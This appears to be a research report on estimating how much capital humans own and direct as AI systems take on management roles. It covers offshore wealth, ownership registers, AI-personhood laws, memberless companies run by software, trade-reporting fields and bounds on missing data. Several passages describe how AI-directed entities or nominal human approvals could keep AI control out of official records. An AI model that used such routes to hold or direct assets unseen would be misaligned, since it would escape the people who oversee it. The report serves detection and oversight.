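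Suppose all countries together report that foreigners own $100 worth of their shares and bonds, but that their own residents own only $85 worth abroad. The missing $15 is an estimate of the securities that people hold through havens. It leaves out bank deposits, which need separate data. If offshore customers keep three-quarters of their money in securities and the rest in deposits, their total offshore wealth is $15 divided by 0.75, or $20. If they keep only 60 percent in securities, the total is $25, so the estimate depends a good deal on what researchers assume about deposits.

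Zucman used this method in *The Missing Wealth of Nations* (2013) and estimated that households held 8 percent of their financial wealth in tax havens in 2008, about $5.9 trillion. James Henry, using several other methods for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, estimated $21–32 trillion for 2010. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, put the figure at about $12 trillion for 2022 in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*. Zucman's approach is the better starting point because it relies on a mismatch that anyone can check in published statistics, but it covers only financial wealth and so leaves out houses, yachts and art.

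None of these estimates can separate wealth that people hide from wealth that no person owns. If an ownerless foundation in a tax haven bought American shares and nobody recorded them as its assets, the shares would widen the mismatch just as the French woman's did. Researchers who add all of the missing wealth to households assume that people own it. They are probably right about most of it, since people have a reason to hide money from tax offices, but the assumption would become riskier if AI systems began to run entities of their own.

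Tax offices now know much more about this wealth. Since 2017, banks in more than 100 countries and territories have reported foreign residents' accounts to their local tax authorities, which pass the information to the customers' home countries. The EU Tax Observatory estimated that about a quarter of offshore financial wealth still escaped tax in 2022, compared with more than 90 percent before the exchange began. Offshore financial wealth did not shrink relative to the world economy, but tax offices could connect more of it to people.

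Some of the money moved from offshore accounts into property. Open Ownership's *Symposium on systems of financial secrecy summary report* mentions earlier research showing that foreign bank deposits in havens fell after the exchange began. Jeanne Bomare found that an extra $45 billion went into British property between 2013 and 2016. By a rough calculation, 9 percent of the financial assets that left the havens went into this property. Anyone who tracked only offshore bank accounts would have thought that people had stopped hiding this money.

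Exchanged data can also include people who don't own the assets. When a company or trust mainly holds investments, the bank reports the people who control it. For a foundation, these may include board members with no claim on its money.

### Separating hidden owners from missing ones

No single check can sort every company without a named owner, but some records are much better than others for particular cases.

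| Record | A person hides | Many people have small stakes | No person has a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder list | A nominee or shell company | Many names below the threshold | A foundation, or a closed group of companies |
| Founding documents | Usually no sign | Ordinary rights for shareholders | No shareholders, or no right to take out money |
| Tax and bank records | Payments to someone the register omits | Payments to many people | Income that reaches no owner |

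Shareholder lists are the cheapest way to identify companies with many small owners. Founding documents are usually the best evidence that an entity has no owner, but someone may still secretly control it and be able to take its money. Payments from the entity to that person could reveal their control, unless they have left the money there.

A researcher could check a sample instead of every company. Suppose 1,000 companies worth 500 million in total have no named owner. She draws 50 of them, with each company's chance of selection proportional to its value. She finds from the records that 30 belong to small shareholders, 10 are ownerless and 6 have a hidden owner, while 4 remain unexplained. Because she sampled by value, she can apply these proportions directly to the 500 million. She estimates that about 300 million belongs to small shareholders, 100 million is ownerless, 60 million belongs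 to hidden owners and 40 million remains untraced. With only 50 companies, the 95 percent margin of error on the ownerless part is roughly plus or minus 55 million.

### Proposals for an asset register

A register of assets could replace much of this work. *Taxing across Borders* (Zucman 2014) proposes a world financial registry that would record who owns financial securities, and argues that it would make tax evasion much harder and help to tax multinational companies. Central securities depositories, which keep the master records of shares and bonds, could supply the starting data. In 2021 the European Commission sought a feasibility study for a European register that might also cover property, companies, crypto-assets, art and gold. Bomare's finding supports this wider scope, because people can move money from registered assets to unregistered ones.

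A record of each asset with its value and all its owners, including those with tiny stakes, would help most in measuring the human-held share. It would include the small shareholders that registers now miss and make it harder for owners to hide, though they could still use nominees. If the rules required every chain of ownership to end in a person, a government, an ownerless entity or an explicit "unknown", a statistical office could add up the value in each category every year. The register would still not show who directs an asset.

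The depositories mostly list banks and brokers, so a financial register would need every intermediary in the chain to pass on its customers' names. Houses, unlisted companies and paintings have no market price on most days, so somebody would have to value them. Even checking the identities of people already on a company register takes a lot of work. Spotlight on Corruption found that Britain's Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance with its identity checks in about six months.

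Privacy is the more serious objection. A single database of everyone's wealth would be very useful to kidnappers, thieves and blackmailers, and a future government could use it to find and punish its opponents. The EU court has already struck down public access to data that reveal much less. Supporters can answer that tax offices and banks hold much of this information anyway, and that countries could link their existing registers for authorised users without copying everything into one place. Statisticians need only totals. But linked databases can leak too. The value of a global register also depends on havens taking part, and they have little reason to do so.

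Smaller changes to existing registers would also help. Advani and colleagues recommend lowering the reporting threshold for overseas owners of British property from 25 to 5 percent and requiring them to state the size of their stakes. If an entry then showed three people with 20 percent each, a researcher would know that 40 percent of the company was still unaccounted for.

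## Finding out whether a person or an AI system directs a holding

Even a complete register of assets and their owners would not show whether an AI system was running a fund or a shop. No country appears to let an AI system hold legal title, so every record would name a person or a company as the owner.

### Whether an AI system can own property

AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, so they have no rights or duties of their own (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). Since 2022, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills to deny them legal personhood. The first to become law, in Idaho, mostly reflected opposition to environmentalism and animal rights and covered AI almost in passing, but newer bills are mainly about AI.

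| State | Content | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No legal personhood for AI, animals, objects or environmental entities | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | No legal personhood for AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | No legal personhood for AI | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Against AI personhood or consciousness | Passed by the House in March 2026, not law by September |
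| Ohio, Missouri | No legal personhood, property or corporate office for AI | Not law by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | No legal personhood, property or corporate office for AI | Failed |
| South Carolina, Washington | Against AI personhood or consciousness | Not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky | AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

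These measures pass easily where they reach a vote. Tennessee's passed 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, made the newest proposal (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). Ohio's bill (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*) belongs to the 2025–26 session and will lapse at the end of the year unless it passes.

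The four laws change little, because AI systems already had no rights. Their main effect is to stop judges, who can arguably make law in the American system, from recognising an AI system as a person. They also leave open whether an AI system may run a company, which is itself a legal person. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* excludes AI systems from its definition of a "person" but includes any entity with legal personhood under state law, so a company that took all its instructions from an AI system would still count as a person. The Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills would go further by banning AI systems from corporate office, but a human officer could still do whatever the system recommended. Laws of this kind keep AI systems out of the ownership records but have little effect on the human-directed share.

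Argentina and Delaware are considering laws that would openly allow companies run by AI. *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that an Argentine Senate committee resumed work in August on a bill that permits automated companies. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) fear that nobody would answer for what such companies do. However, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Their names might appear in a register even if neither made the company's decisions. The Senate appears not to have voted on the bill by early December.

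In Fortune (2026), Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of the firm Norm Ai presented their plan for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which would own property in its own name. An AI agent would manage the company from day to day, and a single member, a person or another company, would have the claim on its profits. Stan notes in *Delaware AIC* (2026) that the secretary of state would run the programme and that the chief executive founded the firm that is building it. On 19 November, Quinn reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) that the bill was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature.

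### Companies without members

An AI system could get most of the benefits of ownership without being a legal person if it controlled a company that nobody owned. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to create such a company. A woman forms a limited liability company (LLC), a common American type of business whose owners are called "members". As the only member, she adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that requires the company to do whatever a piece of software decides. She then resigns, which leaves nobody to overrule the software. The company can still own property and sign contracts.

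A company without members normally has to close. Under the model law that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the model law does not list it among the rules that agreements cannot change.

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) extended the argument to most types of company in most countries. Companies can easily move their legal home to wherever the rules suit them, and governments that compete for incorporation fees have little reason to tighten those rules. LoPucki added that governments, especially in the United States, often cannot tell who controls the companies they register, so they would not know which ones no human controlled.

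Matthew Scherer objected that Bayern relied on gaps in the wording of the statutes. LLC laws, read as a whole, assume that a company has members, and courts tend to avoid interpretations that no legislature could have intended. Scherer preferred to treat an AI system like an agent, such as an employee, whose actions have legal consequences for the person or company it works for.

No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by AI, and Scherer is probably right about how one would rule. But until somebody brings a case, the company would keep its property and its place on the register. An ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate of formation need not name its members, so it would not show that the last one had left. LoPucki's point about what governments know therefore matters to a researcher even if Bayern was wrong about the law.

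Delaware's plan would close Bayern's route for the new type of company. Under the June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AIC without a member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change this. The draft also bars one AIC from being the member of another. The wording might still allow an AIC to own an ordinary LLC that is the AIC's only member, which would leave the two companies with no outside owner. The committee that approves applicants could refuse an applicant if it spotted this arrangement.

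### Four degrees of direction

Measuring the share of capital that humans direct requires a rule for deciding when an AI system directs an asset, regardless of who holds legal title. Distinguishing four degrees of delegation is enough for most purposes. The table shows how they apply to trades in an investment account.

| Degree | What happens | Who directs the asset |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | A person reads a recommendation and decides whether to make the trade herself | The person |
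| AI acts, a person approves | The system prepares each trade, and nothing happens until a person agrees | The person, if she really considers it |
| AI acts within limits | A person sets limits, and the system trades inside them without asking | The system, for whatever the limits leave open |
| AI acts without review | The system trades, and nobody checks in time to change the outcome | The system |

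Acting within limits is the hardest degree to classify. A human fund manager works within a mandate from her clients, and we still say that she chooses the investments, so an AI system with the same mandate should count as directing them too. But limits can be so tight that they leave nothing to decide. If a customer tells a program to keep 60 percent of her money in one share fund and 40 percent in one bond fund, the program only carries out her decision.

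How a researcher classifies the middle degrees can greatly change the result. Suppose a company has 10 million in investments. An AI system advises on 4 million, needs approval for 3 million, acts within broad limits on 2 million and acts without review on 1 million. By the rule in the table, people direct 70 percent of the investments. If the approvals are a formality, people direct 40 percent. If the approvals are real and setting broad limits counts as directing an asset, people direct 90 percent.

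The degree to which a person or an AI system directs an asset can also vary by decision. An AI system might choose an office building's tenants and set their rents without review, while only the owner can sell the building. It is better to publish separate figures for sale, voting and use, because any weights used to combine them into one number would be arbitrary.

An owner can usually dismiss an AI manager or switch it off. This power is valuable, but it does not mean that she makes the decisions. Shareholders can replace a human board, and few people would conclude that they run the company. It is worth recording whether someone can intervene, and how quickly, separately from who makes the decisions.

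### Five cases

Automated investment accounts, often called robo-advisers, are the most familiar case. A customer answers questions about her age, income and attitude to risk, and the program puts her money in a standard mix of funds and restores the mix when prices move. The firm's staff usually choose the funds and write the rules the program follows, so people direct the account even though no person approves the trades. If an AI system started choosing the funds within a broad risk level, the account would become AI-directed, but the customer's statements might look exactly the same.

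A fund run by algorithm raises the same question on a larger scale. Some funds follow a rule that people wrote and buy shares in every company in an index. Others use a model that learns from data which shares to buy, and its designers may be unable to predict its choices. A US mutual fund's prospectus has to name the people primarily responsible for its portfolio, but if a model picks the shares, those people may supervise it closely or hardly at all.

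Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, is a documented example of a company with an AI manager. It opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI system can manage. Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations and hires the employees. Luna cannot own the shop under American law, so the claim on the shop's value belongs to whoever owns the business. Luna's control over stock and prices also does not establish who could sell or close the business.

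There appears to be no documented case of an AI system making a foundation's decisions, but such an arrangement would be easy to set up. Suppose the five board members of a charitable foundation ask an AI system to choose its investments and grants. At first they discuss the system's proposals, but after a few good years they adopt them unread. The foundation's human-held share was zero from the start, and its human-directed share has now fallen from 100 percent to about zero, although the same five people are still on the board. The board may have to consist of people, since Delaware, for example, requires the directors of its corporations to be natural persons.

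A crypto wallet can itself set how much control an AI agent has over the holding. Some wallets require two secret keys for each payment, so an agent with one key needs the approval of the person who has the other. Others let an agent spend up to a daily limit. If the agent has the only key, it acts without review. The public ledger may show the number of keys and the limit, but not whether a person or a program uses each key.

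It can also be unclear who has a claim on the coins. A court would probably say that they belong to whoever set up and funded the agent. But if that person has no copy of the key, they cannot collect the coins, and it is doubtful that the coins should count as human-held. Stories about rich chatbots therefore need checking to see who controls the wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the wallet.

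The next table lists what the three main kinds of data would record in each case. The second column assumes a European or British register, because American companies no longer have to report their owners.

| Case | Ownership register | Household survey | National accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated investment account | Usually nothing, because the customer's stakes are too small | Her shares, funds or managed account | Household shares and funds |
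| Fund run by algorithm | Investors with at least 25 percent, or people who run the fund | Each household's stake in the fund | The fund's assets under financial corporations, and the stakes under the investors' sectors |
| Company with a human owner and an AI manager | The owner | A private business, and perhaps that nobody in the household manages it | The company's assets under corporations, and its shares under households |
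| Foundation with AI-made decisions | The founder and the board members | Nothing | Nonprofits, or households if statisticians cannot separate the two |
| Crypto wallet operated by an AI agent | Nothing | The coins, if somebody thinks of them as hers and the interviewer asks | Often nothing, otherwise the sector that statisticians assume |

Every entry would be the same if a hired person made the decisions instead of an AI system. The foundation's register entry is the most misleading, because the "beneficial owners" it lists would no longer even decide what happens to the property.

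### Records of who made an investment decision

Financial regulators collect some data on decision-makers, mainly to catch insider trading and monitor risks. These records cover securities and funds, so they don't show whether a person or an AI system directs the shop.

The most detailed records come from the EU. Investment firms there must report their trades in shares, bonds and many derivatives to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. The technical standard for these reports, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590, includes one field for the person or algorithm inside the firm that decided to buy or sell, and another for the person or algorithm that carried out the trade. For a person, the firm enters a code based on nationality and an identity number or similar detail. Each algorithm has its own code, which the firm must use consistently. If several people made the decision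 together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility. The European Securities and Markets Authority began consulting on a new version of the standard in 2024, so the fields may change.

Suppose a firm has full discretion over the portfolios of 500 clients. Its regulator could add up all the trades in a year that carried one algorithm's code. That would be a good start on measuring the human-directed share, but it would miss some algorithmic trades. A firm leaves the decision field in a trade report empty when the client makes the choice, so an AI agent trading through a client's own brokerage account would look like the client. Fund managers generally do not have to file these reports. Their brokers file them, and the reports identify the broker's customer but not the algorithm the customer used.

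The reports also cover trades, not holdings. If an algorithm buys shares for 5 million and then decides every day for a year to keep them, the reports show only the purchase. To calculate the value of the holdings the algorithm directs, a researcher would also need the firm's starting positions and current prices. Regulators keep the reports confidential, although some of their own economists have used them for research.

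An "algorithm" in these reports can be a simple rule rather than an AI system. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. A one-line rule that sells a share when it falls by 5 percent meets that definition. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Counting the trades that carry an algorithm's code could therefore greatly overstate the number decided by AI systems.

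A count based on algorithm codes could also understate AI-directed trading. If an AI system recommends a trade and a manager clicks "accept", the firm may enter the manager's code. The algorithm codes therefore give neither a minimum nor a maximum for its amount. A regulator could fix part of this problem by asking firms to classify each algorithm code once as a fixed rule or an AI system, which would be much less work than changing every report.

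The United States has three relevant forms, all designed by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Form 13F is the most useful for measuring the value of the holdings each manager directs. Investment managers with discretion over at least $100 million in listed US shares and similar securities file it every quarter. For each holding, they report its market value, whether they share discretion with another manager, and over how many shares they have sole, shared or no voting authority. Few other public records cover both trading and voting. However, the manager named on the form is usually a firm, and the form does not show whether people or an AI system make the firm's decisions.

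Investment advisers register using Form ADV, which includes how much money they manage with discretion, meaning that they can trade without asking the client, and how much they manage without it. Clients have to agree to trades in the non-discretionary money, so at least formally a human or a client company approves them. People, fixed rules or AI systems could be directing the discretionary money. Advisers also prepare a supplement that names the employees who make decisions for a client, but they give it to the client and generally do not file it.

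Form PF covers hedge funds and other private funds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supplementary tables*, smaller hedge funds file once a year, while qualifying funds worth at least $500 million file quarterly and give more detail about their assets and debts. The form has also asked about strategies, with a separate category for quantitative futures trading. But a quantitative strategy may be a formula that a person wrote thirty years ago, so this category, like the EU's algorithm codes, doesn't show whether an AI system directs a fund's holdings.

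| Record | Coverage | Information about who decides | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU transaction reports | Trades by investment firms | A code for the person or algorithm | Regulators |
| Form 13F | Quarter-end holdings of listed US shares and similar securities | The managing firm, its discretion and its votes | Anyone |
| Form ADV | Total assets that an adviser manages | Amounts with and without discretion | Anyone |
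| Form PF | Assets and debts of private funds | The advising firm and the type of strategy | Regulators and some other authorities; the public sees only totals |

### Adding a "who decides" field

None of these records reliably separates people from AI systems, so governments could require companies and investment managers to state who makes the decisions. One precedent is a 2021 Wyoming law that let companies governed through blockchain software declare in their founding documents whether their members or an algorithm managed them. The Delaware draft is closer to what a researcher needs. An AIC's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it, and its public certificate would name its member and state that an AI agent manages the business.

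But the certificate could include only a short list of items, and neither the company's assets nor the amount of human supervision is on that list. During the initial 30-month test phase, only Delaware companies and similar entities could apply to set up an AIC, although the draft's general definition of a member includes individuals. Each certificate would therefore name another company as the member, and a researcher would have to find out elsewhere whether people owned that company.

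The internal records that the draft requires would be far more informative. The AI agent and the member would each have to document every action they took in a signed record. State officials could inspect these records to see how often a human intervened and in which decisions, but many of the records that regulators receive would be exempt from public information requests. The committee in charge could publish the number of applicants and the results of tests. If it also published the total assets of all AICs, grouped by how much a person or the AI directs each company, researchers could use the figures without seeing any company's secrets.

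Voluntary registration would miss most AI-run businesses. An ordinary LLC already protects its owners from the company's debts and doesn't require them to declare an AI manager or keep a minimum amount of capital. Delaware offers test participants exemptions from some state rules, but a shop like Andon Market can operate without them. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form with the same problem, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains that an A-corp's founders would have to disclose its beneficial owners, and that changes in ownership would be public. Registered A-corps would therefore be easy to trace, but an owner who wanted to avoid attention could choose another form.

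A compulsory field would need to be more precise than an "AI-managed" checkbox. For each kind of decision (purchase and sale, voting, and use), the filer could state whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI system makes it, and which of the four degrees applies. The entry would also need a start date and the name of someone with the power to overrule the system. Researchers could use the dates to distinguish a change in who decides from a correction of an old mistake.

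The best place for the field is in records that already include values. On Form 13F, for example, it could go next to the columns for discretion and voting. Suppose a manager with $2 billion reported that people choose $1.2 billion of its holdings, fixed rules written by its staff choose $500 million, and an AI system chooses $300 million within broad limits. Counting the holdings chosen by the staff's rules, people would direct 85 percent of the portfolio. A company register with the same field would allow only a count of companies, unless someone linked it to the companies' accounts.

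Any exemption for small companies would be easy to exploit. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide their activity among many of them, as Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out in a paper whose summary is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca is concerned with who pays when these entities cause harm, but owners could also divide their activity to stay below a reporting threshold. If companies worth less than 1 million did not have to fill in the field, the owner of a business worth 50 million could split it into 100 companies worth 500,000 each. The threshold would have to apply to everything under the same owner, which again requires knowing who the owner is.

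The most serious weakness is that a person may approve an AI system's decisions only nominally. Suppose an AI system proposes 600 trades a day for a portfolio of 50 million, and an employee spends six hours a day approving them, which leaves 36 seconds for each. The firm could truthfully report that a person approves every trade, and a researcher would then count all 50 million as human-directed, even though the correct figure would be close to zero if the employee never understood or questioned a proposal.

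Firms would have more reason to appoint such approvers if the law rewarded or required human control. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that giving AI systems legal personhood would be disastrous, and its recommendations cover control by natural persons, registration and readable decisions. Readable decisions would help an approver understand what she was agreeing to. Requiring only a human signature might just make the data worse, because it would move holdings from "AI acts without review" to "a person approves" without changing who decides.

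Logs can help show whether an employee reviews the AI system's proposals before approving them. An approver who rejects nothing in a month may be inattentive, or the proposals may all be good. Very short approval times are a stronger sign of inattention, although a competent person can check a routine trade quickly. An auditor could test the employee more directly by secretly adding 20 proposals that clearly break the firm's written investment policy, with a safeguard to stop the trades from going through. If she approved all 20, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that she catches fewer than 14 percent of such errors. The firm should then report that the AI system acts without review, or within limits if the firm's software enforces any.

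This test would show whether the approver notices obvious mistakes, but not whether she could form her own view on a difficult choice, such as whether to sell a factory. For a few large decisions, an auditor could instead ask her to explain the reasons for and against, and compare her answer with what she knew at the time. That takes much longer, so it would be practical only for high-value holdings.

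Errors could also go in the opposite direction, because some firms exaggerate their use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about how they used AI. Firms may report a fixed rule as an AI system if AI attracts customers, or an AI system as a human decision if regulators or the public distrust AI. A change in attitudes to AI could then look like a change in who directs capital, so auditors would need to check samples of both kinds of answer every year.

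## Combining the sources into one estimate with error bounds

None of these sources covers value, ownership and control together, so a researcher has to combine them to estimate the human-held and human-directed shares. In an invented example, an economy's capital has a market value of 1,000 at the end of one year, and there are no debts or cross-border ownership.

### The procedure

The researcher starts by fixing the total, here 1,000. It should be measured at market value on a single date and leave out unfunded pensions. It should come from actual balance sheets, not from predictions like those Bauluz and colleagues make for countries without balance sheets.

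Next she splits the total by sector. On the balance sheets, households hold 800, government holds 150 and nonprofits hold 50. She reports the government and nonprofit holdings on separate lines, so the remaining work concerns the 800 held by households.

She then looks for evidence that people have the ultimate claim on each part of the 800. She uses land records and surveys for homes, tax and bank records for deposits and securities, and shareholder lists for companies, with the matrix method to trace chains of ownership. She counts members of a pension fund as people even if she doesn't know their names. In all, she finds evidence for 750.

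Compilers of distributional accounts would now scale the 750 up to 800. She instead sets the other 50 aside as untraced wealth, because it could belong to people who hide it, to shareholders whose holdings are too small to appear in the registers, or to nobody.

The last step before calculating the shares is to classify who directs each holding. To keep the example short, directing a portfolio means only choosing what to buy and sell, and directing a home or business means running it.

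| Household wealth | Value | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 350 | People |
| Businesses that their owners run | 70 | People |
| Deposits and securities that people manage themselves | 80 | People |
| Accounts in which an AI system trades within broad limits | 60 | AI systems |
| Funds and pension portfolios | 130 | Unknown |
| Companies that their owners do not run | 40 | Unknown |
| Managed accounts | 20 | Unknown |
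| Untraced wealth | 50 | Unknown |

People direct 500, AI systems direct 60, and who directs the other 240 is unknown, so the human-directed share of household wealth is between 62.5 percent (500 out of 800) and 92.5 percent (740 out of 800). The human-held share is between 93.75 percent (750 out of 800) and 100 percent. Across the whole economy, people hold 75 to 80 percent of capital, or 90 to 95 percent if public property counts as human-held.

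### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing data

These ranges follow a method that the economist Charles Manski has developed since the late 1980s. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, splits an average into a part that researchers can calculate and a part that they cannot. Let $k$ be the fraction of wealth with known owners or managers, $m$ the human share of that known wealth, and $u$ the human share of the rest. The overall human share is

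$$S=km+(1-k)u$$

$u$ is unknown but must be between 0 and 1, so $S$ must be between $km$ and $km+(1-k)$. For holding, $k$ is 0.9375 and $m$ is 1. For direction, $k$ is 0.7 and $m$ is 500 out of 560, or about 0.893, which gives the same limits as before. The width of the range is always $1-k$, the unknown fraction of wealth.

A larger sample would shrink the margin of error in an opinion poll, but it would not narrow this range if the proportion of gaps stayed the same, because $1-k$ would not change. The range also covers only missing data, so the true share could be outside it if owners overvalue their homes or an official file names the wrong kind of owner.

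Statisticians more often impute missing values, filling the gaps with values from similar cases. If the researcher assumed that the unknown wealth resembled the known wealth, she would put the human-directed share at 89.3 percent, near the top of the range. Manski objects that nobody can test such an assumption with the data at hand. He cites an unusually frank US Census Bureau document about its housing survey, in which the bureau admits that it "does not know how close the imputed values are to the actual values".

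Most countries in the European wealth survey draw each missing value several times, but this does not show whether the model behind the draws is right. The statistician Donald Rubin, who promoted the technique, argued that the alternatives require special knowledge that typical users don't have. That is a fair defence when a few households skip a question about their savings, but it is much weaker for AI-run entities, which may be hard to trace precisely because they differ from ordinary owners.

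If someone needs a single number, Manski recommends the midpoint of the range, because it minimises the largest possible error from the missing data. The midpoint for holding is 96.9 percent, which could be off by up to 3.1 percentage points. The midpoint for direction is 77.5 percent, which could be off by up to 15 points, so publishing it without the range would be misleading.

Researchers may also be tempted to swap the question for one they can answer precisely. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, criticises economists who do this when they cannot estimate what matters for a policy. A researcher would be doing this if she published the percentage of companies with a named owner, which she could calculate to two decimal places, instead of a wide range for the human-held share of capital.

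### How long a decline could go unnoticed

Suppose the human share falls by one percentage point a year, so 8 of the 800 changes owners or managers every year. Whether the researcher can detect this depends on where it happens. The table shows the ranges after six years.

| Where the 8 a year moves | Human-held share | Human-directed share |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the starting position) | 93.75–100% | 62.5–92.5% |
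| From identified people to recognised non-human owners or AI managers | 87.75–94% | 56.5–86.5% |
| From identified people into the unknown part | 87.75–100% | 56.5–92.5% |
| From people to non-human owners or AI managers within the unknown part | 93.75–100% | 62.5–92.5% |

Even if the records show every transfer, the old and new ranges for holding take 6.25 years to separate, so annual figures would first show the separation in year seven. The ranges for direction take more than 30 years to separate.

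If the decline happens inside the unknown part, the ranges never separate. At one point a year, a decline in human holding could continue within the untraced 50 for about six years, and a decline in human direction could continue within the 240 with unknown managers for 30 years. Transfers from identified people into the unknown part widen the ranges without separating them. A growing unknown part is therefore a reason to investigate, even though tax evasion or worse data would usually explain it.

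Waiting for the ranges to separate is a very strict test. After one year of fully recorded transfers, the researcher already knows that non-human owners have acquired 8, but she cannot rule out that people gained as much within the untraced part. Manski mentions "bounded-variation" assumptions, which limit how much an unknown quantity can vary. For example, she might assume that the human share of the untraced part rises by no more than 20 percentage points over the period. Such a rise could offset a recorded fall of at most 1.25 points in holding and 6 points in direction. If the recorded share falls by one point a year, she could then be sure of a real decline after a little more than 1.25 years for holding and 6 years for direction.

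This assumption is reasonable if the same companies are untraced in both years and for the same reasons. It would be hard to defend after a tax amnesty, which could reveal many hidden human owners and so change the mix of owners who remain untraced.

### Narrowing the range

The width of the bounds depends only on how much wealth is unknown, so the most useful improvement is the one that reduces that amount the most. The next table shows the effect of four improvements to the invented economy's data, each made separately and assumed to work perfectly.

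| Improvement | Wealth it settles | Width for holding, points | Width for direction, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.25 | 30 |
| Find the owners of all untraced wealth | 50, for ownership only | 0 | 30 |
| Ask families who trades in their managed accounts | 20 | 6.25 | 27.5 |
| Add a "who decides" field for companies that their owners do not run | 40 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Add the same field to filings by fund and pension managers | 130 | 6.25 | 13.75 |

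Filings by fund and pension managers narrow the range for direction by more than the other improvements combined. Even if auditors could confirm only half of the managers' answers, the filings would narrow the range by 65, still more than any other change. Finding owners does not narrow it at all. Real economies differ, but these portfolios are large there too. In the French accounts that Bauluz and colleagues reproduce, life insurance and pension funds alone make up about 13 percent of households' gross wealth.

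To estimate how much people hold, sampling the untraced capital would take much less work than tracing all of it. Suppose investigators examine 100 cases from the untraced 50, sampled in proportion to value, and find that 70 belong to people, 10 belong to entities without owners, and 20 remain unexplained. People then hold between 35 and 45 of the untraced 50, so the human-held share is between 98.1 and 99.4 percent. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to roughly 97.6 to 99.7 percent, which is about a third as wide as the original range.

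Assumptions can also narrow the range, but the stronger they are, the less credible the conclusion, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." At the extreme, a researcher could assume that people direct all of the unknown 240. She would get a human-directed share of exactly 92.5 percent, but she would have assumed what she set out to measure.

A weaker assumption might only rank groups by their human-directed share. Suppose two groups of investment firms manage 100 units of capital each. In the group with few analysts, people direct 60, AI systems direct 20 and 20 is unknown, so the human-directed share is between 60 and 80 percent. In the group with many analysts, people direct 40, AI systems direct 10 and 50 is unknown, so the share is between 40 and 90 percent. If the share is at least as high in firms with more analysts, their minimum rises from 40 to 60 percent, and the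 combined range narrows from 50–85 percent to 60–85 percent. Economists call this a monotone-instrumental-variable assumption. It could be wrong, since some analysts may do little except write reports for clients, but the researcher could test it by auditing a few firms of each kind.

Assumptions about an early year may be easier to defend than assumptions about the present. If AI systems could plausibly have directed no more than a tenth of the unknown 240 in the year of the first estimate, the minimum human-directed share for that year rises from 62.5 to 89.5 percent. A fully recorded decline of one point a year would then separate the ranges after just over three years rather than 30, without any assumption about the later years. This is a good reason to collect evidence on automated trading now, while people who remember how their firms worked can still be interviewed.

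### Common mistakes

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. In the invented economy, households own fund shares and pension rights worth 130, and the funds own securities worth 130. Counting both gives household wealth of 930. Comparing this sum with the balance-sheet total reveals the error, because the sum is too high by 130, the value of the funds' assets.

Dividends between companies can also cause profits to be counted twice. Suppose a holding company earns 60 from its own business and receives a dividend of 40 from a subsidiary that earned 100. Each company reports a profit of 100, for a total of 200, but together they earned only 160. *How Business Income Measures Affect Income Inequality and the Tax Burden* (Aaberge, Modalsli and colleagues, 2024) therefore subtracts dividends from indirectly held companies when dividing Norwegian profits among the owners.

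Ring, Seim and Zucman (2026), in *Personal Holding Companies, Tax Progressivity, and Inequality*, use consolidated accounts where they can. They set the owner's stake in a subsidiary to zero if the parent company's accounts already include that subsidiary. They do the same for companies in which the parent holds between 20 and 50 percent, because the parent's consolidated accounts normally include its share of those companies' profits.

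Mixing book and market values can produce a large false decline in the human-held share. Ring and colleagues found that Norway's wealth tax values shares in private businesses at a tenth of their market value. If the researcher valued the invented economy's 110 of private businesses this way but kept the market-value total of 800, she would find evidence for only 651 of human wealth instead of 750. The minimum human-held share would drop from 93.75 to 81.4 percent. She could catch the error by comparing tax values with actual sale prices for a few businesses.

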